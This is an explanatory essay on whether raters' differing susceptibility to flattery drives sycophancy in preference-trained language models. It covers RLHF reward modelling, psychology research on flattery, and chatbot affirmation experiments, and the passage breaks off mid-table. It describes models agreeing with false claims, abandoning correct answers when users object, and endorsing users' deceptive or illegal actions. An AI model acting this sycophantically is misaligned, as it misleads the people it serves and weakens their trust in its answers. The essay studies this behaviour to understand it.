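# Do individual differences in susceptibility to flattery drive sycophancy in preference training?

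## Preference training, sycophancy and the proposed cause

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with, validate or praise its user when the case does not warrant it. For example, a sycophantic chatbot might praise a hopeless business plan or drop a correct answer because the user objected. The usual explanation is preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people prefer. If people prefer flattering answers, the model learns to flatter. A more specific explanation is that some people may be much more susceptible than others, meaning that flattery or agreement raises their opinion of an answer more, and that their choices may pull the model towards sycophancy.

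### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it on example requests with good answers, so that it replies to questions rather than merely continuing the text. Preference training usually comes next, and its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2022.

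Preference training uses comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks for a caption to a holiday photograph. One answer supplies a caption that mentions the Moon. The other points out that nobody could see the wall from that distance and offers a different caption. These answers form a mixed pair, in which one answer agrees with a user's false claim and the other corrects it. A rater reads both and marks the better one, often on a five- or eight-point scale. Developers then commonly reduce the rating to a simple preference for one answer.

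The rater may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes both arrangements. For HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. On the website Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. Some feedback involves no comparison between answers. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal for an April 2025 update, and later judged that this and other changes may together have made the model more sycophantic.

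No developer can ask a person to judge every answer a model produces during training, so the next step is to build a substitute. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score, for any prompt and answer. Its training relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which ties scores to choices:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

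Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the raters' choices.

The formula is easier to handle in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their scores. If 75 raters in 100 prefer the Moon caption to the correction, the odds are 3 to 1 and the log-odds are about 1.10, so the reward model fits best when it scores the agreeing answer about 1.10 points above the correcting one. If 90 in 100 prefer it, the odds are 9 to 1 and the log-odds are about 2.20. Going from 50 raters to 75 therefore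 adds as much to the score difference as going from 75 to 90.

The formula depends only on differences in score, so adding the same constant to every answer's score changes nothing. A rater's generosity to all answers therefore doesn't affect their choice between two of them, but a tendency to favor answers that agree with them does. The formula also includes the prompt and the answers but has no term for the person choosing. A single reward fitted in this way to everybody's choices is a pooled reward.

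The last step changes the language model itself, which at this stage goes by the name of the policy. It writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this process finds answers that score well and are bad, since the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and Lambert counts sycophancy among the common signs of such over-optimisation. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting. The policy maximises

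average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/β).

In the Moon caption example, suppose the starting model agrees with the false claim 20 per cent of the time, or odds of 1 to 4, and every agreeing answer scores 1.10 points above every correcting one. With β at 1, the odds triple to 3 to 4, and the policy agrees 43 per cent of the time. With β at 0.5, the odds grow ninefold to 9 to 4, and the policy agrees 69 per cent of the time. Real training only approximates this solution. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization, which adjusts the policy directly from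 the pairs but solves the same underlying problem.

### What counts as sycophancy

The plainest kind of sycophancy is agreement with a false claim. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants of that period and found that accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often analysed it under that name without correcting them, although they could identify the real author when asked.

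A model can also give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user objects. In another of these tests, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. The user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model apologised and switched to India. Changing an answer can be the right response, because the first answer may have been wrong. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) therefore count only "regressive" changes, in which the model abandons a correct answer for an incorrect one.

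Other cases have no correct answer to check against, such as when a user describes a quarrel and asks who was in the right, and the model takes the user's side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or illegality. A model can also endorse a user's view just by accepting the premise of a question. In an example from *ELEPHANT* (2025), someone who was nearly hit by a car asks how to become more fearless. A model that only lists tips accepts that the fear is a problem, when it may have been sensible.

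Assistants can also be sycophantic by praising the user's work. Sharma and colleagues had assistants comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. The comments were more positive when users said they had written the text and less positive when they said they had not, though the text stayed the same. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise is for things users have produced. Praise and agreement don't always occur together. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A model may accept the 5 without complimenting the user, or call the user fantastic and still answer 6. A rater could plausibly enjoy the compliment but dislike the wrong sum, so someone susceptible to one kind of sycophancy may not be susceptible to the others.

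Agreeing with a correct claim belongs to none of these kinds, and a model that objects to one just to be independent is making a mistake. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for sycophancy. The user must give a cue, such as a belief or a hope; the answer must shift towards it; and the shift must reduce accuracy or scrutiny, or weaken a needed correction. Warmth alone does not meet these conditions, nor does changing an answer in response to new evidence. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define sycophancy more narrowly as agreement with a false stance that the user has stated or implied. This definition leaves out undeserved praise and one-sided advice, but it is much easier to put into an equation.

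A model may also repeat a user's error because it doesn't know the answer, rather than out of deference. To rule this out, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* examines only questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt is neutral.

A rater may keep choosing answers that agree with users because the users are mostly right. A preference for flattering answers is similarly hard to interpret, because flattery, meaning praise intended to please or win over its recipient, is sometimes accurate. Mixed pairs give clearer evidence of a bias toward agreement, since the answer that agrees with the user is the less accurate one.

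### The hypothesis in four links

The idea that differences in susceptibility drive sycophancy is a chain, and each link can fail separately.

1. People differ stably in susceptibility. The differences have to persist from one occasion to the next and across topics, or there is no such thing as a susceptible rater, only a susceptible afternoon. Passing conditions can bias labels too, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) deals with shifts in a rater's state, but that is a separate mechanism with its own remedies.

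2. The differences show in the labels. This is less obvious than it sounds, because a paid annotator is often judging flattery aimed at somebody else. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might still favour the agreeing answer: it feels kinder to the user, or the rater holds the same false belief. The label looks identical in both cases, and a person who really thinks the wall is visible from the Moon may have no special weakness for agreement. They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the author of the prompt also does the labelling. Lambert lists whether the same person should do both jobs as an open question.

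3. Merging the labels carries the differences into the reward. On a false claim, what counts is the reward gap, the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones. Only choices on mixed pairs can open that gap, since a comparison between two agreeing answers reveals nothing about how either would fare against a correction. A pooled reward keeps no record of who chose what, so differences between raters can affect it only through the combined pattern of choices (the mathematics of the merging decides how).

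4. Optimisation turns the reward into behaviour. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under light optimisation, agreement with false claims rises when the reward gap is positive and falls when it is negative. How far it moves also depends on the starting model. One that agrees with the Moon claim once in a thousand answers would, in the calculation above with β at 1, end up at about three in a thousand. Yang and colleagues doubt that this stage accounts for most of the sycophancy in finished models, having found much of it in place beforehand.

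### Three claims that sound alike

The full hypothesis is that differences in how much raters like flattery and agreement make models more sycophantic than they would otherwise be. It is easy to confuse this with the claims that raters like flattery and agreement on average, or that some raters like them more than others. Both of those claims could be true even if the differences between raters did not make models more sycophantic.

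Two hypothetical pools of raters illustrate the distinction. In one, every rater chooses the agreeing answer in 60 per cent of mixed pairs. In the other, half the raters choose it 50 per cent of the time and half 70 per cent. The average is the same, so the first claim holds equally for both pools, but the second holds only for the varied pool. The third claim is that the varied pool produces the more sycophantic model. If every rater labels equally often, though, both pools supply 60 agreeing votes in every 100, and a pooled reward fitted to those totals would be the same for both. The third claim therefore needs another mechanism. The more susceptible half might give more of the feedback, or the developer might combine the choices in a way that doesn't simply count votes.

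Most research on preference data measures raters' average preference for agreement. Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was among the better predictors of which answer raters chose, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker preference for agreement that varied across datasets. Neither result shows how this preference is distributed among raters. The average would be positive if all raters mildly preferred agreement, but also if a few strongly preferred it and the rest were indifferent.

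If sycophancy comes from a taste for agreement that raters share, modelling raters individually would help little, because a reward fitted to any one of them would also favour agreement. The developer would have to correct that bias directly, for instance by penalising agreement with false claims. If sycophancy instead comes from differences in how susceptible raters are to flattery, modelling them individually or keeping their rewards separate could reduce it, even if the average taste for agreement stayed the same.

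## Who is persuaded by flattery and when it backfires

The hypothesis first requires that people differ stably in their susceptibility to flattery. Psychology experiments bear on this, although nearly all of them concern flattery between people, in offices, shops and laboratories. They give good evidence that flattery works on average. There is less evidence about whom it works on best, and some of that evidence conflicts.

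### Ingratiation and its tactics

Much of this research goes back to *Ingratiation*, a 1964 book by the American social psychologist Edward E. Jones. Ingratiation is behaviour meant to make another person like you, and Jones thought people usually want to be liked in order to get something else, such as a loan, a raise or a good grade. Two of the tactics closely resemble what a sycophantic model does. One is flattery, which psychologists call other-enhancement, and the other is opinion conformity, or agreeing with the other person's views. People can also ingratiate themselves by doing favours or by making themselves look good.

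Roos Vonk, a Dutch psychologist who ran several of the later experiments, adds gentler tactics in an encyclopedia entry also called *Ingratiation*. They include asking questions, smiling a lot, showing loyalty and bringing up things the two people have in common. Only the motive separates these from ordinary friendliness. For example, helping a friend study for an exam is ingratiation if you do it because you want to borrow their car afterwards. The motive may be unconscious, and Vonk suspects that people ingratiate themselves far more often than they think.

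*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) traces sycophancy in language models to training data and optimisation rather than to calculated self-interest. Research on flattery between people is still relevant because recipients react to the motive they perceive, whether or not it exists.

People mostly want things from those with more power than themselves, so the standard case of flattery is an employee praising a boss. Onlookers spot it easily because they can see that the employee depends on the boss, but the boss is often less suspicious. The employee prefers not to notice wanting something and the boss enjoys the praise, so neither has much reason to question it. Jones called this an "autistic conspiracy", using "autistic" in an older sense that meant thinking ruled by wishes.

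### Why recipients believe it

Praise is pleasant to hear, and most people think well enough of themselves to find it plausible. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, argue that this is why recipients often fail to examine a flatterer's motives. They also point to reciprocity. It is hard to dislike someone who thinks highly of you, and a compliment can make its recipient feel obliged to return the favor. Presumably someone could disbelieve the compliment entirely and still feel some of that obligation.

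These mechanisms needn't vary together. Someone with a low opinion of themselves might find praise hard to believe but be just as grateful for it as anyone else. "Susceptibility to flattery" may therefore be several different tendencies, which would make it harder to find a single type of susceptible person.

An onlooker who hears the same compliment gets no pleasure from it and owes nothing in return. *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (Vonk, 2002) compared onlookers with recipients. Rogers and colleagues cite it for the findings that flatterers gain credibility with the people they flatter and that onlookers are more likely than recipients to see cynical motives.

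In some studies of job interviews the interviewer scores the candidate, and in others a separate observer does. *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) pooled 18 articles covering 8,635 people. When the interviewer did the scoring, the correlation between candidates' efforts to make a good impression and their ratings was 0.27. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) When an observer did it, the correlation was 0.11, and the data were consistent with no effect. For tactics directed at the interviewer, such as flattery, agreement and favours, the correlation was 0.21 when the interviewer scored and 0.09 when an observer did.

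Vanity may not fully explain why flattery sways interviewers more than observers. Peck and Levashina attribute the gap to mental load, since an interviewer has to ask questions, listen and form a judgment at the same time, while an observer only has to judge. Their figures give this some support, because self-promotion and similar tactics show much the same gap (correlations of 0.30 for interviewers and 0.13 for observers) even though they don't flatter the interviewer. If load is the main cause, a hurried onlooker could be nearly as easy to sway as the person being flattered. That possibility matters for paid annotators, who often judge answers to strangers.

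### How large the average effect is

*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) is a meta-analysis of earlier research. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on how well people thought the ingratiator performed and a significantly stronger effect on how much they liked the ingratiator. Choosing the better of two answers is closer to judging performance than to judging how much one likes someone, so the smaller effect is probably more relevant to raters, although a rater who enjoys an answer may not keep the two judgments apart.

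Higgins and colleagues (2003) estimated how strongly ingratiation at work correlates with favourable assessments. Peck and Levashina report those correlations as 0.33 in laboratory studies and 0.21 in field studies. Squaring them shows that ingratiation accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in assessments in the laboratory and about 4 per cent in the field. That is a modest influence on any single judgment, but it could still matter a great deal to a training process that combines many thousands of judgments, if the influence always runs in the same direction.

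Peck and Levashina's analysis found that flattery and other tactics directed at the interviewer had a correlation of 0.15 in the laboratory and 0.20 in the field. A lower figure in the field would have been plausible, because a manager has to live with a bad hire and a student in a mock interview does not. The ranges of uncertainty overlap too heavily to conclude that real stakes make people either more or less resistant. Field correlations also don't establish cause, since an employee who gets on well with a boss may pay more compliments and receive better ratings even if the compliments have no effect.

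Gordon found that the size of the effect depended on several moderators, meaning traits or circumstances that change how strongly ingratiation works:

- the tactic
- how transparent the ingratiation seemed
- whether it was directed up, down or across a hierarchy
- whether the person judging was its target or an onlooker
- the gender of the person judging
- the setting in which researchers collected the data

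Of these moderators, only gender is a lasting characteristic of the person judging. A meta-analysis can only compare what the original researchers recorded, and they were more likely to record gender than low self-esteem, so this doesn't establish that personality hardly matters. The first moderator suggests that evidence about praise may not carry over to agreement.

### Flattery that recipients see through

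Pointing out flattery may not be enough to counter it, because people may believe flattery even when it seems insincere. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta found evidence for this in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010). Participants read a department store leaflet that praised their fashion sense, though its writer had never met them and plainly wanted to sell them clothes.

The researchers distinguished explicit attitudes, which people form deliberately and can correct, from implicit attitudes, which arise automatically. To measure implicit attitudes, they gave some participants only five seconds to answer each question about the store, while others had unlimited time. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where both researchers worked, the hurried group rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably. People with time to think discounted the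 compliment, but their initial good impression seems to have persisted as an implicit attitude.

That comparison alone does not rule out the possibility that people in a hurry might be kinder to any leaflet. A second experiment addresses this better because it included a rival store whose leaflet contained no flattery. When participants chose between coupons for the two stores straight away, 54 per cent took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80 per cent of those who came back three days later to choose. The suspicion had apparently faded faster than the warm feeling. In a third experiment, reading about the store's high prices and narrow range lowered people's explicit opinion of it but not their implicit one.

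These experiments were small. Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors, reports that 55 students read the leaflet. If the coupon experiment was similar in size and had equal groups, the difference between 54 and 80 per cent would be about seven people.

Chan and Sengupta also changed how participants felt about themselves beforehand by having them write for a few minutes. Some wrote about a part of their personality that they valued, and others about a part they wanted to change. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that self-criticism strengthened the effect of the leaflet on implicit attitudes, while self-affirmation weakened it. HKUST's account goes further and describes the participants who affirmed themselves as unaffected by the flattery. However, research on self-esteem does not show that people who always think poorly of themselves are the most susceptible.

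### Self-esteem

Two theories make different predictions about how people with low self-esteem respond to praise. According to self-enhancement theory, everyone wants to think well of themselves. A stronger version adds that this desire is greatest in people with low self-esteem, because it is least satisfied, so praise should please them most. According to self-verification theory, people want predictability. They rely on their view of themselves to make sense of how others treat them, so they trust information that confirms it, even when it is unflattering. This theory predicts that someone who feels socially awkward will doubt a compliment on their charm and may think less of the person who gave it.

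Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987), in *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire*, tested the theories against each other. They gave a self-esteem questionnaire to a large group of psychology students and recruited from the top and bottom fifths, so they were comparing people on self-esteem as a trait rather than a passing mood. Each of the 106 participants read a speech aloud while an evaluator supposedly watched through soundproof glass. Five minutes later the experimenter gave the participant one of two handwritten evaluations that the researchers had prepared in advance. One described the participant as socially confident and at ease with strangers, and the other as anxious and full of doubt. Participants then rated the evaluation and the evaluator, and reported their mood.

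Higher numbers in the table mean more favourable ratings. The last column shows how much better participants rated the evaluator or the evaluation when the evaluation was favourable.

| What participants rated | Self-esteem | After praise | After criticism | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for the evaluator | High | 12.90 | 7.00 | +5.90 |
| Liking for the evaluator | Low | 12.92 | 10.07 | +2.85 |
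| Competence of the evaluator | High | 26.29 | 12.11 | +14.18 |
| Competence of the evaluator | Low | 18.19 | 22.47 | −4.28 |
| Accuracy of the evaluation | High | 32.45 | 10.50 | +21.95 |
| Accuracy of the evaluation | Low | 20.62 | 29.22 | −8.60 |

The results partly supported both theories. Both groups were in a better mood after praise than after criticism, and both liked the person who praised them more than the person who criticised them. But participants with low self-esteem thought the critic was more competent and the criticism was more accurate than the praise. Praise also improved their mood no more than it improved anyone else's, which is evidence against the strong form of self-enhancement theory.

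Whether people with low self-esteem are susceptible to flattery depends on what you ask them. They liked the flatterer more than the critic, though by a smaller margin than the other group did, but they thought the critic was the better judge. Self-esteem might therefore have quite different effects on raters who pick the more enjoyable answer and raters who pick the more accurate one.

After praise, the two self-esteem groups liked the evaluator equally well (12.90 and 12.92). They differed only in their reactions to criticism, which people with high self-esteem resented more. A mixed pair also offers a choice between approval and correction. Raters who love agreement and raters who can't stand correction might both choose the agreeing answer, so their choices would look the same.

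This experiment should be interpreted cautiously for several reasons. It compared praise with criticism and included no neutral evaluation. The evaluator had nothing to gain, so the praise was not flattery in the usual sense. The researchers also deliberately compared people at the two extremes, which makes the role of self-esteem look larger than it would in an ordinary group. Even so, the "low" group's average score was 46, just below the scale's midpoint of 48. Some of that group's doubts about themselves may also have been justified, since independent observers who watched the speeches rated them as less sociable and self-confident than the others. A person who rejects undeserved praise is being accurate, so it would be odd to say that they differ in susceptibility from someone whose confidence is deserved.

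Whether self-esteem affects how people respond to a compliment can also depend on their circumstances, such as whether they have a partner. Gagne, Khan and colleagues (2008), in *When flattery gets you nowhere*, studied people who received positive feedback from an attractive stranger. Discounting such feedback can help people in relationships avoid temptation. Among participants with partners, those with low self-esteem discounted it, while those with high self-esteem were more inclined to accept it and protected their relationships by finding the stranger less attractive.

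Chan and Sengupta found that self-criticism made flattery more effective, while Swann and colleagues found that low self-esteem made praise less believable. One possibility is that the experiments measured different reactions. Chan and Sengupta's result concerns implicit attitudes, and Swann's participants rejected praise only when they made considered judgments about accuracy and competence. Another is that temporary self-criticism has a different effect from lasting low self-esteem. Someone who has just written about a fault may badly want reassurance but still believe they are basically capable, so they both welcome the praise and believe it. Someone who has felt inadequate for years may welcome the praise without believing it. Both explanations are guesses, because no experiment described here combined the two methods.

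### Narcissism and the need for approval

Narcissists may be less receptive to flattery than one would expect. Psychologists distinguish grandiose narcissism, which involves self-enhancement and a feeling of superiority, from vulnerable narcissism, which involves low self-esteem, shame and distrust. Grandiose narcissists should find praise pleasant and obviously true, but they also tend to underestimate other people, so they may not value those people's good opinion. Vulnerable narcissists tend to see others' intentions as malevolent, which should make them harder to flatter.

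The closest large body of evidence concerns advice. Stöcker and Schütz (2024), in *Don't tell me what to do! Narcissism and advice taking*, pooled 11 studies with 2,697 participants. In the typical experiment, participants make an estimate, learn what an adviser thinks and then give a final answer, and the researchers calculate how much the advice changed their estimate. People with more narcissistic traits took slightly less notice of advice, whether or not the adviser was an expert, and this result held up under various checks. Individually, the published studies found that narcissists took less advice, but one unpublished dataset found no relationship and a master's thesis found the opposite.

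None of this tests flattery directly, but it suggests one way narcissism could affect mixed pairs, because a correction is a kind of advice. If a narcissistic rater dismisses the correcting answer, they will choose the agreeing one, even if they take no special pleasure in agreement. The effect would be small if it resembled the one for advice.

The need for approval seems an even more direct candidate, since someone who craves approval ought to reward those who supply it. *Self-esteem and the need for social approval* (1972) reports an experiment on people whose self-esteem had been measured beforehand as high, moderate or low. Participants evaluated a fictitious fellow participant, either anonymously or believing that this person would read the evaluation and then meet them. The prospect of a meeting affected the groups' expressions of liking differently, and the pattern fitted the hypothesis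 that people with high and low self-esteem both need approval more than those with moderate self-esteem.

This is evidence about giving approval in order to get it, and it doesn't show whether the same people are easy to flatter. If they are, the relationship between self-esteem and susceptibility would be U-shaped, with the least susceptible people in the middle. A comparison of the top and bottom fifths, like the one by Swann and colleagues, couldn't detect that.

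### Status and gender

Predictions about how status affects susceptibility to flattery also conflict. Powerful people tend to overestimate how much their subordinates like them and are poor at seeing other people's points of view, so they might believe every compliment. But they know that their subordinates want things from them, so they might doubt that the praise is sincere. In *Poisoned Praise*, Kunstman, Fitzpatrick and Smith (2018) tested these predictions by giving students power for the length of an experiment.

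Participants worked with a fictitious partner they believed was real. In the first experiment, they took the role of boss, subordinate or equal. A boss controlled the raffle money and bonus course credits and expected to evaluate the subordinate. Each participant wrote a short essay on how their personality resembled a cheetah, an elephant or a monkey, and a computer then sent warm praise that appeared to come from the partner. Participants rated how far their own qualities explained the praise, and how far other factors did, such as the partner's wish to be liked. The rating for other factors minus the rating for their own qualities measured how much they discounted the praise.

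Among the 121 participants kept in the analysis, bosses discounted the praise more than subordinates or equals did. Role accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in discounting. Bosses also rated their partners somewhat worse on traits such as fakeness, though this result was weaker.

A second experiment, with 140 participants, added a neutral response that called the essay "fine". Bosses discounted this too, so part of their reaction to praise was a general disregard for what a subordinate thought. But when the response was praise, bosses also formed a worse impression of the subordinate than subordinates did of bosses. There was no such difference when the response was neutral.

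The researchers assigned the roles at random, so the bosses' suspicion came from the situation and not from their being more suspicious people to begin with. Real managers might differ, because they have had years of practice and some may have got where they are by enjoying attention. The researchers also excluded anyone who guessed that the partner was fictitious, 13 people in the first experiment and 25 in the second. These people were presumably among the least trusting, and their responses would have been especially useful.

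The evidence on gender is hard to use. Gordon's meta-analysis lists the gender of the person judging as a moderator. Swann and colleagues found that it made no difference to any of their results. Cavazza and Guidetti's *Captatio Benevolentiae* also reports no gender difference in an Italian experiment on political flattery, but only 16 of the 63 participants were men. With about five men in each of its three conditions, the experiment could detect only a very large difference. The effect in the meta-analysis may be real but small, or the studies with more women may have differed in some other way.

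### When flattery backfires

The bosses Kunstman studied disliked a flatterer they suspected of wanting something, and customers can react to salespeople in the same way. Cavazza and Guidetti summarise earlier work, including a study by Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in which flattery persuaded customers less, or even put them off, once they suspected an ulterior motive. A customer who has not yet paid has good reason to suspect that a shop assistant is praising a jacket to sell it.

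In *Deliberative and Automatic Bases of Suspicion*, Main, Dahl and Darke (2007) found in four experiments set in shops that people reacted to flattery more negatively than the situation warranted, which they call the "sinister attribution error". They think suspicion can arise automatically as well as through deliberation. This is hard to reconcile with Chan and Sengupta, whose participants seemed to like the flattering store automatically and to become suspicious only on reflection. Perhaps flattery from a person standing in front of you triggers automatic suspicion in a way that a leaflet doesn't. If so, the implicit benefit of insincere flattery may depend on how it reaches people, and it isn't obvious whether a chatbot is more like the person or the leaflet.

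Flattering a superior can backfire with people who observe it. In *The slime effect*, Vonk (1998) ran five experiments on how people judge someone who is pleasant to their superiors. If the same person was unpleasant to subordinates, participants found them extremely dislikeable and "slimy". The pleasantness towards superiors had already made participants suspicious, and the unpleasantness towards subordinates confirmed their suspicion. Participants were so ready to see this pattern that they sometimes wrongly perceived someone as nicer to superiors than to subordinates. They also noticed the pattern without prompting, however much time they had to think.

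Being pleasant to a superior seems less damaging when it isn't paired with cruelty. In a smaller study, *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates*, Vonk (1999) asked 129 people to judge 20 behaviours. They judged likeable acts more moderately when the actor directed them at a superior, giving the flatterer less credit but not condemning them.

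Too much praise can also make flattery obvious. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, teaches that effective flattery is specific, restrained and about something the target cares about but isn't sure of. It adds that people who agree with a powerful person on important matters can avoid suspicion by disagreeing on minor ones. This is teaching material rather than an experiment, but it fits Gordon's finding that transparency matters. It also suggests that raters who punish gushing answers could still reward more skilful flattery, which might teach a model to flatter more subtly instead of answering honestly.

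### What onlookers think of the flatterer and the flattered

Onlookers are usually harder to please than recipients, but they don't always disapprove. Cavazza and Guidetti had students imagine a candidate for a university board who told an audience, "I've always valued the students of this department." Some participants belonged to the department that received the compliment, some belonged to another, and a third group read the speech without it. Students from the flattered department rated the candidate significantly higher than those who read no compliment. Ratings from the onlookers in the other department fell in between and didn't differ reliably from either group's.

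In a second experiment, with 175 students, a political candidate addressed either university students or farmers. This time the compliment improved the candidate's image with both the flattered group and the onlookers. How strongly participants identified with the audience made no difference, and suspicion of the candidate's motives didn't explain the results. The researchers suggest that onlookers took the praise as a sign of kindness. Vague praise for a whole group may also look less like grovelling than a compliment to one's boss does.

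Onlookers can feel envy when someone else receives a compliment that seems sincere. In four experiments, Chan and Sengupta (2013), in *Observing flattery*, found that onlookers might approve of such a compliment on reflection but had a negative implicit reaction to it, because they compared themselves with the recipient. Yet this envy could lead them to behave in ways that suited the flatterer, so even an onlooker who gets no praise may not be a neutral judge.

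Observers also judge the person who receives the flattery. Rogers and colleagues ran seven main studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants, on leaders who do favours for people who flatter them. Observers often concluded that the leader had been naively taken in by the flattery. The researchers suggest that observers assume everyone shares their scepticism, so a leader who rewards flattery seems to have missed something obvious. Observers considered these leaders less competent, felt less committed to them and thought their organisations less fair. Leaders they didn't know could seem slightly warmer, since granting a favour is friendly.

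This gives people with an audience a reason to resist flattery, or at least to hide that they enjoy it, but a person alone with a chatbot has no such reason. Du and colleagues point out that other people seldom witness sycophancy from AI, so the recipient rarely sees anyone disapprove of it.

### How much is trait and how much is situation

Only repeated tests could show that susceptibility to flattery persists across occasions and topics, and neither Swann and colleagues nor Kunstman and colleagues flattered any participant more than once. Self-esteem is fairly stable, so the finding that it predicts reactions to praise is indirect evidence of lasting differences in susceptibility. But that finding comes from one occasion and one kind of compliment.

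In the experiment by Swann and colleagues, the order of the questionnaires changed the effect of praise on liking about as much as self-esteem did. Participants in the top fifth of self-esteem liked the praising evaluator 5.90 points more than the critical one, compared with 2.85 points for those in the bottom fifth. The difference was 5.58 points for participants who reported their feelings first, and 2.19 points for those who first considered how accurate the evaluation was and how competent the evaluator was. Either the delay or the thinking may have reduced the effect. If something similar happens to raters, asking them to check an answer for accuracy before choosing could matter as much as their individual traits.

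Self-esteem mattered much more for judgments of competence than for liking. For competence, the overall preference for the praising evaluator accounted for 10 per cent of the variation that the experiment could explain, and the difference between the two groups accounted for 85 per cent. For liking, the overall preference accounted for 67 per cent and the difference between groups for only 9 per cent. In this experiment, then, people generally tended to like those who praised them, but they differed in whether they believed them.

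Averaging can hide this kind of division. One group strongly preferred the praising evaluator and the other slightly preferred the critic, but the midpoint of the two groups' competence ratings favors the praising evaluator by about 5 points. That average could look like a mild weakness for praise that everyone shares.

People seem to differ in lasting ways that affect how they react to flattery, but nobody has shown a general trait of being easy to flatter. The best evidence concerns self-esteem, and the direction of its effect depends on the question. The evidence on narcissism and the need for approval is indirect. Randomly assigned circumstances, such as a brief writing exercise or a temporary position of power, also changed people's reactions within a single session. Any group of raters will probably include some who are more susceptible than others on a given day, but it is much less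 certain how many of them would still be more susceptible a month later, when judging answers on another subject.

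## How people differ in their reactions to flattering chatbots

People might be less suspicious of praise from a computer than from an employee or salesperson, because a computer gains nothing from a raise or a sale. They might also find its praise worthless for the same reason. Researchers have studied reactions to computer flattery since the 1990s, and the recent experiments with chatbots are much larger than most experiments on flattery between people. People often prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that opposes them. Researchers have looked for traits that predict who has the strongest preference and found very little, but most of these experiments could have missed even quite large differences.

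### Early experiments with computers

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. Some received sincere praise, some generic feedback, and some flattery they knew was unrelated to their performance. The flattered group felt better than the group with generic feedback, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of both the interaction and the computer. They reacted much like the people who received sincere praise, even though they knew the compliments were empty. This fits what Chan and Sengupta later found with their shop leaflet.

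With about 14 people in each group, this experiment could detect only large average effects and was very unlikely to show who was most susceptible. Later researchers looked for moderators, factors that change the size of the effect. Johnson, Gardner and Wiles (2004), in *Experience as a moderator of the media equation*, found evidence that people's experience with computers was linked to how far they responded to computers as they do to other people, the tendency that the term "media equation" describes.

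In *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?*, Lee (2010) compared two explanations for why people respond socially to a computer's flattery. They might do so because the computer seems human, or because they respond to any compliment out of habit, without thinking about where it came from. If habit is the reason, analytical people should be less susceptible and distracted people more so. Lee therefore examined people's thinking style and how distracted they were, as well as how human the computer seemed.

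In a related trivia-game experiment from the same year, participants rated a computer with a recorded human voice more favourably than one with a synthetic voice, and they followed more of its suggestions. But the human voice didn't make flattery more effective, so it made people more positive towards the computer without moderating the effect of flattery.

### Affirming answers to personal quarrels

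The computers in these early experiments could offer only stock compliments. A language model can side with a user on the details of their own life, and Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on how people react when it does. In the first two, participants imagined being in a quarrel where online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read an answer that either took their side or agreed with the commenters. In the third, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

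Participants rated the affirming answers higher in all three experiments and were more willing to return for advice on similar questions. The table shows the increases in points on a seven-point scale, with 95 per cent confidence intervals (the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data) in brackets.

| Experiment | Participants | Increase in quality rating | Increase in willingness to return |
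|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | 0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) |
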